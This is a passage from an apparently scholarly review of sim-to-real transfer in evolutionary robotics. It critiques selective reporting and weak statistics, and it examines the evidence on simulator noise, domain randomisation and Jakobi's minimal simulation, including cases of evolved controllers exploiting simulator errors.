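Scoring by eye can also introduce bias. Cowling knew which controller was running while scoring each trial, and later checked all 1,340 entries against recordings. The check changed sixteen successes to failures and six failures to successes, which cut the number of successes from 473 to 463. Some of the errors were clerical and the net change is small, but errors like these could matter in a group of ten trials. The criterion for success can be unclear too. Three members of Kress-Gazit's team watched a robot pour ice into a sink and then tip the cup over while putting it down.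 Two called it a failure and one called it a success.

### Selection that leaves no record

Other kinds of selection are hard to prove, even when readers suspect them. The most familiar is showing a video of a single success. If only 30% of a method's controllers transfer, a researcher who tests ten has a 97% chance of at least one success to film. If only 10% transfer, the chance is still 65%. A video of a working robot therefore hardly distinguishes a good method from a poor one, and viewers cannot tell how many attempts came before it.

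Researchers may also drop failed runs, sometimes for good reasons such as a flat battery. But a bad controller can itself cause a hardware fault. If a violent gait snaps a leg and the researcher excludes the run as a hardware failure, the study omits a failure that it should count against the method. One comparison of neural-network methods on a robot swarm avoided this problem by keeping every run. It is unknown how often other groups drop runs without reporting it.

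Tuning the simulator until a transfer works is probably common, and much of it is ordinary engineering. *Evolutionary robotics* acknowledges that reproducing a simulated result on the robot can take tedious trial and error. But a researcher who adjusts the friction, optimises again and retests until the robot walks has corrected the simulator by hand. If the paper then attributes the successful transfer to added noise, it misidentifies the cause. The robot trials used for tuning should also be counted among those the method required.

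The same problem arises when a person adjusts the method itself between attempts. In a doctoral thesis, Ligot (2023) argues that earlier protocols for comparing methods on robot swarms did not follow the principles of fully automatic design, and that the literature had long confused fully automatic design with semi-automatic design, in which a person may intervene. Francesca and Birattari propose testing every method on several tasks without adjusting it for each one.

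The hardest practice to detect is publishing only the robots that work. Suppose 20 groups each test one controller from a method that transfers 30% of the time. About six will get a working robot, and if only those six publish, the literature will show six successes out of six. There is no direct evidence of how often this happens in evolutionary robotics, and the suspicion rests mainly on researchers' incentives. The failures that are published are usually those of the baseline, which make the remedy look better. A published failure of the remedy is therefore more credible than a published failure of its baseline.

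### What surveys have counted

Reviews of evolutionary robotics describe the evidence as thin. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis wrote in 2017 that most experiments still took place in simulation after more than 20 years of research. Francesca and Birattari found that robot tests were often only "isolated demonstrations". They also reported that, with very few exceptions, each method had appeared in only one study, by its inventors, and they knew of no third party that had included someone else's method in a study. In 2023, Ligot still described most of the literature as "a collection of feasibility studies". None of these sources gives the share of papers that used physical robots, repeated the runs or compared methods.

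By a rough count, Francesca and Birattari's review describes 17 studies on designing swarm controllers before deployment, six of which used simulation only. Francesca's own group ran the two clearest comparisons of design methods on physical robots, with 20 robots, and its methods performed best in both. Since the review aimed to highlight notable work, the wider literature probably has weaker evidence.

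Neighbouring fields provide firmer numbers. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025) examined 79 studies from 2020 to 2024 and found that 41 used simulation only, 18 used physical robots only and 20 used both. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of these, 89 reported an experiment on a real robot, but 19 of the 89 did not give the number of trials. Among the 39 papers that gave a number of real trials per task or condition, the most common number was ten and the median was 15. Abuelsamen treats the reporting figures as lower bounds because some papers counted as giving no number may have given one that the survey missed.

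### Better practice and its cost

Recent guidance addresses several of these problems. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise researchers to write down the success criterion beforehand and have someone else apply it. They also recommend alternating the methods within one session, not telling the evaluator which is running, and reporting counts as well as percentages. They set no minimum number of trials, but Abuelsamen proposes about 100 to estimate a single success rate to within ten points, and 57 matched pairs to detect a 20-point difference between two controllers. The Toyota team, which warned that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise", ran 50 hardware trials for each combination of task, controller and condition.

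Most of this advice, however, is suited to comparing two finished controllers rather than judging a reality-gap remedy. Abuelsamen's protocol requires only three training runs, which by its own account give a range but not an interval. A study of a remedy needs more than three runs but can use fewer trials of each controller.

The usual objection to running more robot trials is that they take too long. Abuelsamen estimates that the proposed protocol would need 942 trials to compare two controllers on three tasks, or about 16 hours at one minute per trial, not counting repairs and scoring. Defenders of the early papers can add that those studies were meant only to show that transfer was possible. *Evolutionary robotics* accepts that a study with a purely practical aim may evaluate only the final robot.

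That defence is sound as far as it goes, and the mistake is made by anyone who later cites such a paper as proof that a remedy works. The argument about expense is weaker, because extra runs happen in the simulator and use computing time rather than robot time. Testing ten unprotected and ten protected controllers three times each takes 60 robot trials. At Cowling's pace, with at most 30 seconds per trial and 20 for the reset, that is about 50 minutes. A legged robot that falls over would need longer, but a paper can report how many runs it left out without any extra trials. Francesca and Birattari regard the expense as unavoidable and suggest that laboratories share robots, as physicists share particle colliders.

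Better statistics can also reduce the number of trials needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) proposes sequential tests and applies them to graded scores. In a sequential test, researchers check the result as they go and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Abuelsamen cites a case in which a difference took 18 trials to establish with graded scores and would have taken 80 with yes-or-no scores. Researchers have to set the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the result looks good is another form of selection.

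Simulated trials can supplement real ones, as in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. According to Abuelsamen, this approach saves up to a quarter of the real trials when paired real and simulated results agree closely, and none when they are unrelated. It will probably save the fewest trials on controllers that exploit the simulator.

### A checklist for transfer claims

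1. How many separate runs produced the controllers that the researchers tested on the robot? If the answer is one, the result concerns a controller and not a method.
2. Did an unprotected baseline get as many runs and as many robot trials, including any used for tuning?
3. Who chose the controllers for the robot, by what score, and before or after seeing them on it?
4. Does the paper account for every run and every trial, including broken robots and abandoned attempts?
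5. Did the researchers define success beforehand, and did the person scoring know which method was running?
6. Did they alternate the methods in the same session, or test them weeks apart?
7. Did anyone change the simulator, the fitness function or the remedy's settings after a robot trial? If so, do the reported results come from fresh trials?
8. Could chance explain the difference? With ten runs a side and three baseline successes, the remedy needs nine.
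9. Has a group with no stake in the remedy repeated the result?

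## Evidence on noise

In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues tested controllers developed with simulator noise against controllers developed without it, using the same physical robot for both. Many later studies lack this control.

### Three noise levels on one robot

The experiments used a Khepera, a small two-wheeled research robot with eight infrared sensors, six at the front and two at the back. The sensors can measure either the distance to nearby objects or the brightness of the surrounding light. The researchers built a simulator from measurements of the robot and evolved neural networks for two tasks. In the first, the robot had to drive fast and straight around a 50 cm square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the second, it had to reach a desk lamp from the far end of a larger arena.

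For each task they ran the search five times with no noise, five times with noise as strong as they had measured on the real robot, and five times with double that. The searches were short. Each of the thirty runs scored 1,000 controllers, in two 20-second trials apiece. The researchers then gave each evolved controller two marks out of ten, one for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and one for how closely the real robot's behaviour resembled it. The average marks were:

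| Noise in the simulator | Resemblance, obstacle avoidance | Resemblance, light seeking | Resemblance, both tasks | Quality in simulation, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

Jakobi and colleagues reported these averages without a significance test. Five runs per noise level are too few to settle either task alone. In each task, controllers evolved with measured noise beat those evolved without noise in 20.5 of the 25 possible pairings, counting a tie as half, but significance on a rank-sum test would require about 23. Pooling the tasks gives ten controllers per level and p-values of about 0.015 for measured noise against none, 0.02 for measured against double, and 0.7 for none against double. The Bonferroni threshold for three comparisons is 0.017, so the first difference is barely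 significant and the second narrowly misses.

These calculations assume the marks are accurate, but the researchers awarded them themselves, and the paper mentions no attempt to hide which noise level a controller came from. Two of the three researchers had already argued in print that simulators should include realistic noise, so they had reason to expect measured noise to do best. If they gave each measured-noise controller one point too many, its real advantage over no noise was one point instead of two, and p rises to about 0.2. One point is a small difference on this scale, since robots they described as "a little noisier" than their simulated versions got anything from 6 to 8.

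Some evidence counts against a crude bias, though. That description covers nine robots, three with noiseless controllers and six with measured-noise ones, and both groups average exactly 7.0. The raters also don't seem to have rewarded robots for doing well, since the marks for quality and resemblance are almost uncorrelated across the thirty controllers (−0.06). A subtler bias could still have affected the descriptions. The difference is probably real, but its size is unknown.

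The simulator with measured noise was also the most accurate of the three, so its success may only show that controllers transfer better from an accurate simulator. Doubling the noise gave an average of 6.1, barely better than the 5.9 with no noise, although extra noise should have helped if noise also blurred the simulator's other errors, as the researchers had hoped. Jakobi and colleagues claimed only "some (inconclusive) support" for blurring, based on the controllers transferring even though the simulator ignored differences between individual sensors.

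### Exploits from too little noise and too much

The paper describes two failures in enough detail to show that they were exploits. The first occurred in an obstacle-avoidance controller developed in a simulator without noise, where the same situation always produces the same reaction. The controller always turned by exactly 90 degrees. Four such turns return a robot to its original heading, so the simulated robot could circle its square arena indefinitely and score well. Its network could not detect obstacles on one side, but this didn't matter as long as the robot kept to its circuit.

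The real robot never turned by exactly 90 degrees. These small errors add up. If each turn is typically off by 3 degrees, the heading will typically be off by 15 degrees after 25 turns. The robot couldn't settle into its circuit, and because of its blind side it hit things. The controller scored 5 for resemblance, and three other noiseless controllers scored lower, so nobody could have identified it as an exploit from the marks alone.

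The second exploit came from a simulator with double noise and, unlike the first, depended on high noise. The controller used two light sensors, one on each side, and each drove the wheel on the opposite side. A light on the left therefore sped up the right wheel and turned the robot towards the lamp. But because of where the sensors sat, both were only just lit when the robot faced the lamp directly. The network sorted sensor readings into bands, and with little noise the two readings were never high enough at the same time to drive both wheels forward, so the robot would jitter on the spot.

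With double noise, the simulated robot moved forward because random fluctuations occasionally lifted both readings out of the lowest band at once, which made both wheels turn. Its behaviour in simulation earned a good mark of 7. The real robot, with half as much noise, jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall. The mark for resemblance between the simulated and real behaviour was 2, the lowest of all thirty.

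A hypothetical threshold illustrates why halving the noise mattered so much. If a reading has to rise by two standard deviations of the real noise to leave the lowest band, a single sensor on the real robot does this in 2.3% of readings, and two independent sensors do it together in 0.05%. With double the noise, the same rise is only one standard deviation, so the figures become 16% and 2.5%. At ten readings a second, the simulated robot would get a push forward about every 4 seconds and the real one about every 3 minutes.

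Simulated noise can be wrong like any other part of the simulator, and a search can exploit the error. Both exploits appeared in searches of only 1,000 evaluations. Jakobi and colleagues present them as examples and don't count how many of the other controllers relied on the wrong noise level. They report no exploit among the ten controllers evolved with measured noise, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%. Jakobi's later minimal simulations guard against reliance on noise by varying conditions between trials.

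### Sampled and correlated noise on real robots

The light seeker needed two sensors to jump at once, and how often that happens depends on whether their noise is independent. Simulators usually modelled this noise as independent. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, placed two light sensors an inch apart and recorded both for a minute. The correlation between their readings was 98% in a dim room and 76% with the lights on. Under a bulb, the correlation was 85% at two feet and 5% at one foot.

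Meeden's simulator therefore added two kinds of noise to each reading, one that neighbouring sensors share and one that each sensor has to itself:

reading = noiseless value + shared noise + own noise

If the shared noise ranges over ±*d*% of the reading and each sensor's own noise ranges over ±*i*%, the correlation between two similar sensors is about *d*²/(*d*² + *i*²). With 3% shared noise and 2% own noise, the correlation is about 9/13, or 69%.

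Meeden tested this on a physical Khepera robot that had to turn on the spot to face a light, while a random disturbance changed its heading every fifth step. Ten runs used the mixture of 3% and 2%, and ten used 5% independent noise. When Meeden loaded the controllers onto the robot, both groups' scores dropped sharply and did not differ significantly. The mixture scored significantly higher only after five more generations of evolution on the robot itself, with 0.795 against 0.763 out of a maximum of 1 (p < 0.05).

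A second pair of experiments with 10% noise found little difference, 0.770 against 0.757. One of the four comparisons (two noise levels, each before and after further evolution) was significant, at a threshold that allows one false positive in twenty. Every version also contained some noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether noise is better than none. Double noise and no noise did about equally well in the 1995 ratings, which therefore don't support Meeden's view that earlier work, including the 1995 study, showed too much noise to be safer than too little.

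Miglino, Lund and Nolfi (1995), in *Evolving mobile robots in simulated and real environments*, also used a physical Khepera. They built their simulator from samples of the robot's own sensor and motor behaviour, and evolved controllers for obstacle avoidance. According to *Evolutionary robotics*, the controllers were very simple networks, and fitness rewarded speed, driving straight and avoiding obstacles. Miglino, Lund and Nolfi reported that a "conservative" form of noise could significantly reduce the gap between simulated and real performance. Where performance still fell, a few generations of evolution on the robot produced robust behaviour. A second team had thus found that noise helps, but on the same easily simulated robot.

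More recently, Silva, Correia and Christensen (2017) tried to separate the benefit of noise from that of sampling real sensors. In *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots*, they evolved controllers for the Thymio II, a small wheeled robot with infrared sensors, in three simulators that differed only in the sensors. One had perfect readings, another added random noise of about 5%, and the third used samples from real sensors. After 30 runs in each simulator, they used each simulator's best controller to start five one-hour runs of further evolution on the robot. A fourth group of runs started from random controllers.

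For obstacle avoidance, the share of successful tests during that hour was 9.5% after simulation with perfect readings, 6.5% with noisy readings and 85.8% with sampled readings, compared with 38.0% after random starts without simulation. Adding noise therefore didn't help, and simulation with either perfect or noisy readings prepared the robot worse than no simulation. The differences were not significant in two other tasks, finding a target area and gathering three robots in one place.

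This result counts against simple noise, but less strongly than it appears to. Silva and colleagues reduced 30 runs to one starting controller per simulator, so the results from all five hours on the robot depended on that controller's strengths and faults. Their p-value for obstacle avoidance (below 0.0001) comes from comparing successes and failures in individual tests, so it is weak evidence about what the three simulators would usually produce.

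### Noise in an unstable system

In *Transfer of Neuroevolved Controllers in Unstable Domains*, Gomez and Miikkulainen (2004) used a cart on a short track with two hinged poles, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. The controller pushes the cart 50 times a second to keep both poles upright. The poles fall if the controller does nothing, whereas a small wheeled robot such as the Khepera would stand still.

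The experiment used a simulator based on the standard equations of motion in place of a physical cart. The training simulator was a neural network that had learned to imitate those equations from 500 examples. This setup let the researchers evolve 1,200 controllers and choose how inaccurate the training simulator should be.

They added noise in two different places. Sensor noise changes what the controller sees, while the simulated cart moves exactly as before. Trajectory noise changes where the cart and poles actually go. If Φ is the training simulator, π the controller, *s* the state of the cart and poles, and *v* and *w* random disturbances, then the next state is

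- with sensor noise: *s*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*s*ₜ, π(*s*ₜ + *v*))
- with trajectory noise: *s*ₜ₊₁ = Φ(*s*ₜ, π(*s*ₜ)) + *w*

All 100 controllers evolved without noise failed within 50 steps (one second) of being transferred. Sensor noise kept the poles up a little longer, but in 300 runs at most two controllers reached the target of 100,000 steps. With trajectory noise and the most accurate training simulator, up to 91% succeeded. The best noise level was the highest one tested, so the point at which more noise starts to hurt is unknown.

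Gomez and Miikkulainen explain the difference by what controllers learn under each kind of noise. Unreliable sensor readings teach a controller to damp the poles' swinging quickly, which works only as long as the poles respond as they did in training. Trajectory noise constantly throws the poles off their expected path, so the controller has to learn to recover. In the researchers' example, the simulated and "real" paths diverged after about 50 steps under both kinds of noise, but the controller trained with trajectory noise coped with the divergence. This is good evidence that noise can make controllers tolerant of imprecision, but it doesn't suggest that the failed controllers had been exploiting an error. The "reality" also had no friction, delays or wear beyond what the researchers had put there.

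Later groups have often added noise by default, which makes its contribution hard to isolate. In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2016), controllers evolved with "conservative" noise generally worked on real boats, even though some boats differed in speed from the simulated ones by up to 20%. The paper attributes this partly to varying the starting positions and number of robots. Noise also does not guarantee that controllers will transfer to real robots. The neural-network methods in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* all performed much worse on a real swarm than in simulation, despite noise in the simulator.

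### Training with and without domain randomisation

Domain randomisation extends the idea from sensor readings to the simulated world itself. *Body Randomization Reduces the Sim-to-Real Gap for Compliant Quadruped Locomotion* (Vandesompele, Urbain and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the best-controlled tests on a physical robot. According to Vandesompele and colleagues, Tan and colleagues (2018) had earlier found that randomisation made the gaits of a stiff commercial four-legged robot slower but more stable. Vandesompele's own robot, Tigrillo, weighs 950 grams and has springs for knees, which makes it much harder to simulate.

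The researchers first adjusted the simulator until its knee sensors responded to a set of leg movements much as the real ones did. They then evolved gaits with different amounts of randomisation in spring stiffness, foot friction and the balance of weight between front and back. At the highest of the four main settings, the standard deviation of the spring stiffness was 40% of its calibrated value. They did five runs at each setting and five without randomisation as a baseline, and tested every final gait five times on the robot.

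Two of the five baseline gaits worked, compared with 16 of the 20 randomised ones. The rest shuffled on the spot or kept falling over. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.11, so the result is encouraging but could easily be due to chance. The main weakness is that there were only five baseline runs, and adding more randomised runs would hardly have helped. When the researchers raised the standard deviation to 200%, none of the gaits worked.

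The scores in simulation strengthen the case somewhat. The baseline gaits outperformed the randomised ones on the calibrated body without any variation, but did worse on average on the robot. A search that fits the simulator too closely should produce this reversal, but the gaits need not have exploited an error. They may just have been finely tuned to one set of values, since they lost their balance more easily than the randomised gaits when the researchers changed the simulated body one property at a time.

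Two recent studies of vehicles report starker results. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), the researchers trained a controller without randomisation or noise. In simulation, it stayed upright about as often as the randomised version and was only slightly slower, at 2.6 metres per second. On the physical bicycle, controllers trained this way caused strong vibrations and an immediate fall. Because the researchers removed every form of variation at once, the result doesn't show which one mattered. The vibrations could mean that the controllers relied on impossibly clean sensor readings, or that they corrected too hard for a real motor to follow.

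*Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) removed one kind of variation at a time from the training of a car that slides around a figure of eight. The researchers tested each version 100 times in simulation:

| Version | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Full randomisation | 75% |
| Without random disturbances to the car's motion | 80% |
| Without varied tyres | 73% |
| Without varied paths | 73% |
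| Without varied starting states | 46% |

The simulation results favoured leaving the disturbances out, but only the fully randomised version worked on the real car. The researchers conclude that the disturbances are essential for coping with effects missing from the simulator. They may be right, but if only the full version transferred, the versions without varied tyres or paths also failed, so the result doesn't show that the disturbances mattered more than the other variations.

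The car shows why simulated ablations (experiments that remove one component of a method at a time) are poor evidence about transfer, though they are still common. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) removed groups of randomised properties and tested the results in simulation. Success fell below 70% without varied soil or obstacles, and to about 80% without varied camera settings. Varying soil or obstacles therefore helped more than varying camera settings in simulation, but the order could be different on a real excavator, as it was for the car.

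For robot arms that rely on cameras, *AffordSim* (2026) did run the ablation on a real robot. Five controllers trained on simulated demonstrations had to put a banana on a plate, with ten trials per setting. One never succeeded, and the other four did better when the training data varied object positions, background and lighting. The best of them, Pi 0.5, went from one success to five (p = 0.14 for that controller alone). Varying the lighting made almost no difference.

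More variation did not always help. Pi 0.5's success rate rose from 30% to 50% when the area of training positions widened from 10 cm to 20 cm, then fell to 40% at 30 cm. Each rate comes from ten trials, so these differences could be chance, and the wider areas also had up to nine times as many demonstrations. None of this is direct evidence about exploits, because these controllers learned by imitation. For them, randomisation works much like a larger and more varied set of examples.

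### Randomising or measuring

Researchers can instead use time on the robot to measure its properties, which leaves less to randomise. Rizvi and Tomar compared the two approaches directly in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026), though with a second simulator in place of a robot. A controller had to swing up and balance a pendulum without being given its mass or length. The researchers varied the number of measurement trials on the "real" pendulum from 0 to 50 and the randomisation range from zero to ±50% around the best estimate, with ten training runs per combination.

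The score was a cost, so values closer to zero are better. Without measurements, the score was between −717 and −771 at every randomisation width. Five measurement trials without randomisation brought it to about −420, and ten brought it to −344, with little left to gain after that. Once the controller had any measurements, randomisation never helped, and the widest setting worsened the score by 165 to 198 points. A controller trained across the whole plausible range of pendulums, which included the true values, scored only −749.

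This was close to the best possible case for measurement because the training simulator used the right equations and had only two wrong parameters, so a good enough estimate could make it exact. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge this, and expect randomisation to help more when the simulator leaves out friction, delays or contact. They cite work by Valassakis and colleagues in which applying random forces to the simulated robot worked about as well as a more complex adaptation method when the model was wrong in this way. Even with the right equations, randomisation without measurements helped when the initial guess was far enough from the true values. Controllers trained with the widest randomisation may also have needed more training than they got.

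Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, provide the best evidence on real robots that careful measurement can replace randomisation. They hung each robot in the air, recorded its legs swinging for 20 to 60 seconds, and searched for the joint properties that best reproduced the movement in simulation. For a typical four-legged robot, they fitted about 49 numbers: the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each of twelve joints, and one overall delay. They then trained walking controllers without randomising any of these numbers.

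The controllers transferred to three main robots, and the researchers used the method on ten more, so randomising a robot's own dynamics is not necessary for transfer. But they did vary ground friction and terrain, push the simulated robot and add noise to its sensor readings, so training still included noise. On the four-legged robot ANYmal, they compared the fitted simulator with two other models of its motors, all three without randomised dynamics. A fourth controller, trained with randomised dynamics, would have shown whether measuring the dynamics was better than randomising them or only sufficient for transfer.

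Many methods now combine the two approaches by using robot data to choose what range to randomise over. *Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2023) reviewed these methods and found that researchers had rarely compared them with each other. Its benchmark covers four, again with one simulator standing in for reality. Methods that collect new data with each successive controller did worse when that controller was poor, and those that work from a fixed recording sometimes failed because replaying the recorded commands led the simulated robot away from the recorded motion.

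A wide fixed range may also make the controller too cautious, while a narrow one may leave out conditions the robot meets. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out to solve this problem in *Beyond Domain Randomization*. They recorded how a two-legged robot moved when it carried up to 80% of its own weight or was put on an oily floor. They used these recordings to further train a neural network that had learned to predict the robot's movements in simulation, then finished training the controller inside that network. They describe the resulting performance on the robot as competitive with conventional methods.

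The network is itself a simulator, so a controller can exploit its errors too. Dai and colleagues guard against this by having several versions of the network's output stage predict each movement. Where the predictions disagree, the network probably has too little data to be reliable, so training discourages the controller from going there.

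## Evidence on minimal simulation

Minimal simulation also relies on random variation. Jakobi makes small random changes to the features that the task needs and large ones to everything else.

### Why the two amounts differ

Jakobi uses the term "base set" for the features that the task needs. For a wheeled robot, these might include how the wheels respond to commands and how the sensors respond to a nearby wall. Any other feature of the simulation that could influence a controller is an "implementation aspect", which has no basis in reality.

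A controller's fitness is its average score over several trials, and the simulator changes from one trial to the next. In symbols (not Jakobi's own),

fitness(*c*) = (1/*n*) × Σ score(*c*, *b*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ)

where *n* is the number of trials, *b*ᵢ is the version of the base set in trial *i*, and *a*ᵢ is the version of the implementation aspects.

If the versions of *a* have nothing in common, only a controller that ignores *a* altogether can score well every time. Jakobi concedes that removing everything the versions share may be very difficult, but expects a controller that ignores an erratic feature to be much easier to find by search than one that uses it.

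Applying the same treatment to the base set would leave the controller with nothing to steer by. But the model of the base set is always slightly wrong, so Jakobi varies it by about as much as the designer thinks it could be wrong. Ordinary sensor noise belongs to the base set, so its level should change between trials too.

Averaging over trials matters because a bad controller can score well by luck. A controller that relies on an implementation aspect that suits it in 80% of trials has an 11% chance of being suited in all ten trials of a fitness test, and about a 1% chance of being suited in every trial of two such tests. In one of Jakobi's searches, the program retested both parents whenever they bred, which would expose most such controllers.

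### Conditions for transfer

Jakobi states that a controller will transfer if it depends on nothing outside the base set and tolerates the differences between the simulated base set and the real one. This is true almost by definition. Nobody can confirm the second condition beforehand, because a robot trial is needed to test whether the controller tolerates those differences.

The formula assumes that the real *b* lies in the range the designer chose. If it does, a controller that ignores *a* and scores well for every *b* in that range will work on the robot, but tests in the simulator can't confirm this assumption. The designer may have misestimated the range, or the model may have left out something, such as momentum, that no setting of its numbers can imitate.

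The testable claim is that enough variation produces controllers that meet both conditions. Jakobi calls this the radical envelope-of-noise hypothesis, but treats it as a methodology to be judged by its usefulness and says that the guidelines do not guarantee success. A failed transfer is only weak evidence against the claim, because the designer can always conclude that some feature varied too little. A stricter test would fix the ranges of variation in advance and count how many of the reliably high-scoring controllers then work on the robot.

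Jakobi judges success by whether the robot reliably does the task. This doesn't require comparing real behaviour with simulated behaviour, a comparison that may be impossible when the simulated world looks nothing like the real one. The experiments therefore give scores for the real robot, but not the drop in performance from simulation or the disparity between simulated and real behaviour.

### Jakobi's three robots

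The 1997 paper reports two experiments. Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap* (1998), describes the third.

| Task | Runs | Controllers tested on the robot | Robot trials | Successes | Unprotected baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze with a light cue | Not stated | 1 | 60 | 60 | None |
| Telling a triangle from a square | Not stated | 1 | 200 | 195 | None |
| Eight-legged walking | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None |

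In the T-maze, a Khepera drove down a corridor and passed a light on its left or right. At the junction it had to turn towards the side where the light had been, so the controller needed memory. The simulator was about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. After 40 to 60 cm, it moved the simulated robot to the middle of a second corridor and turned it through 90 degrees to face the wall. A real robot would have the opening of the first corridor behind it at that point, but the simulated one had a solid wall. The simulator therefore made the readings from that stretch of wall sometimes high, sometimes low and sometimes random, so that no controller could use them. It also varied the width of the corridors, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit stretch from trial to trial.

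A search of about 1,000 generations took four hours on a workstation and would have taken 17 months on the robot. Jakobi tested one of the resulting controllers 20 times in each of three corridors, and it turned the right way every time. The narrowest corridor was 11 cm wide, while the simulated ones were all at least 13 cm wide. Sixty successes in 60 trials imply that this controller's true success rate is at least 94%. But because Jakobi tested only one controller, the proportion of the method's controllers that would succeed could be anything above 2.5%.

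The second robot was a camera hanging from a motorised frame, which moved it around a small black arena as if it were on wheels. It had to approach a white triangle rather than the white square beside it, while overhead lamps flashed at different frequencies. The base set contained little more than the robot's movement and two facts about brightness on a scale from 0 to 15. A point on the black wall gives a reading between 0 and 13, and a point on a white shape gives 14 or 15. The readings within those ranges changed at random over time in some trials, changed as the robot turned in others, and stayed constant in others. Points on the floor or ceiling could give any reading. The program also shifted the corners of the shapes by up to 5 cm and tilted the camera's view, because the real robot's mirror was warped and slightly misaligned.

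Three of the five failures on this robot came from the starting position furthest from the triangle, and Jakobi thinks the robot would almost certainly have succeeded in those with more time. Another happened while Jakobi was standing in the light, polishing the rails. In the fifth, the robot drove into a wall, and nobody could explain why.

This experiment can be compared with controllers that other University of Sussex researchers had earlier evolved for the same task on the robot itself, but not with an unprotected baseline. The earlier controllers were about 80% reliable in suitable lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps. But Jakobi's controllers also used a different type of neural network. Jakobi had first tried the earlier network and search algorithm in the new simulator, and repeated runs failed to produce a reliable controller. The better result could therefore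 be partly due to the network. The failed runs also show that the variation can make the search much harder.

### The objection from walking

Listing the relevant features is fairly easy for a wheeled robot in a corridor but harder for a walking robot, because its feet slip, its legs collide and its body can drag on the ground. Jakobi's third robot was about 30 cm long and had eight legs and sixteen motors. It had to walk forwards, turn away from objects it sensed to either side, and back away from anything it hit. Jakobi acknowledges that sixteen motors moving at once often produce completely unpredictable movement.

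The designer modelled only good walking. In the simulator, each leg pushed its side of the robot along by an amount that shrank as the foot rose. This is physically wrong, since a raised foot pushes nothing. But a controller went fastest by lifting the legs swinging back into position as high as possible and keeping the others firmly on the ground, which is how a real robot should walk. The fitness score also included penalties for losing balance and for dragging the body. The simulator modelled most ways of moving the sixteen motors incorrectly, but the designer had arranged the errors so that exploiting them did not improve a controller's score.

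According to Jakobi, practically every run produced a reliable controller within about 3,500 generations, and these controllers walked and avoided obstacles satisfactorily on the robot. Jakobi admits that readers must accept this as a "bald statement of fact", because the robot had no sensors to record its leg movements and a printed paper cannot show video. Jakobi could still have reported the number of controllers and trials without sensors or video.

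The walker is evidence against the objection only for robots whose contact with the ground is simple when they walk well. An eight-legged robot meets this condition because it can keep four feet on the ground and its weight between them, and engineers already know what a good gait looks like for such a machine. A robot that bounces on springs, or whose fastest gait involves some slipping, has complicated contact even when it walks well. Mouret and colleagues attributed much of their four-legged robot's reality gap to slipping feet and unstable gaits. Jakobi concedes that in many set-ups the dynamics of successful behaviour may not be obvious in advance or different in kind from those of other behaviour. The method also prevents the search from finding a good gait that the designer has not thought of.

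Filliat, Kodjabachian and Meyer (1999), in *Evolution of neural controllers for locomotion and obstacle avoidance*, used a minimal simulation for a six-legged robot and report that the controllers transferred successfully. This is a useful second case from another group, although the groups were in contact (Kodjabachian had found a bug in Jakobi's program). It doesn't extend the evidence very far, because a six-legged robot can also keep at least three feet on the ground.

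### A test with ten runs

*Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots* (Quinn, Smith and colleagues, 2003) reports the most informative later use of minimal simulation. The team also worked at Sussex, and one member, Husbands, had co-written the 1995 noise study. Three identical wheeled robots, each with four infrared sensors and no way to exchange messages, had to move a metre as a group without colliding or losing each other. The sensors pick up both reflections and the other robots' beams, and their readings do not distinguish the two. Quinn and colleagues measured the robots roughly, set a range for each uncertain property, and drew new values from these ranges for every trial. Each fitness test used 60 trials at first and 100 later.

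They made ten runs and stopped four early because they looked unpromising. They then scored the best controller from each of the other six in 5,000 simulated trials and tried it on the robots. The top three averaged 99.7, 99.2 and 98.5 out of 100 in simulation and transferred with no apparent loss of performance. The other three averaged 95.0, 93.0 and 89.8 and did noticeably worse on the robots than in simulation. They systematically tested only the best controller on the robots, and it succeeded in all 100 trials.

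Three of the six controllers transferred, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 12% and 88%. Quinn and colleagues expected weaker controllers to transfer less well, because a controller that fails under some of the simulated variation may also fail on the real robot. The three that transferred had the three highest simulated scores, which would happen only one time in 20 if scores were unrelated to transfer. However, less dependable controllers might also lose more performance on the robot when evolved without any variation, and Quinn and colleagues report no such baseline to test this.

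The results also show that reliability is a demanding standard. Even the weakest of the six controllers scored at least 96.8 in three-quarters of its simulated trials. Jakobi predicts transfer only for controllers that are reliable across the whole range of variation, but he gives no score at which a designer can stop the search.

### Variation, knowledge or an easy task

Jakobi's successes have at least three possible explanations, and the experiments do little to distinguish between them. The wide variation may have stopped controllers from using false features of the simulator. The designer's knowledge may have been enough by itself, because the simulator accurately modelled the few things that mattered. Or the tasks may have tolerated so much error that controllers from a cruder simulator would have worked too.

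Variation cannot explain why the eight-legged walker's controllers worked on the real robot, because Jakobi added none to meet either condition. The simulator relied on the designer's knowledge of good walking, and some of that knowledge may have been unnecessary. In an early version, a bug applied the penalty for losing balance more or less at random, yet the controllers still walked perfectly well on the robot. This is the closest Jakobi's three experiments come to an unprotected baseline, and it suggests that the task was forgiving.

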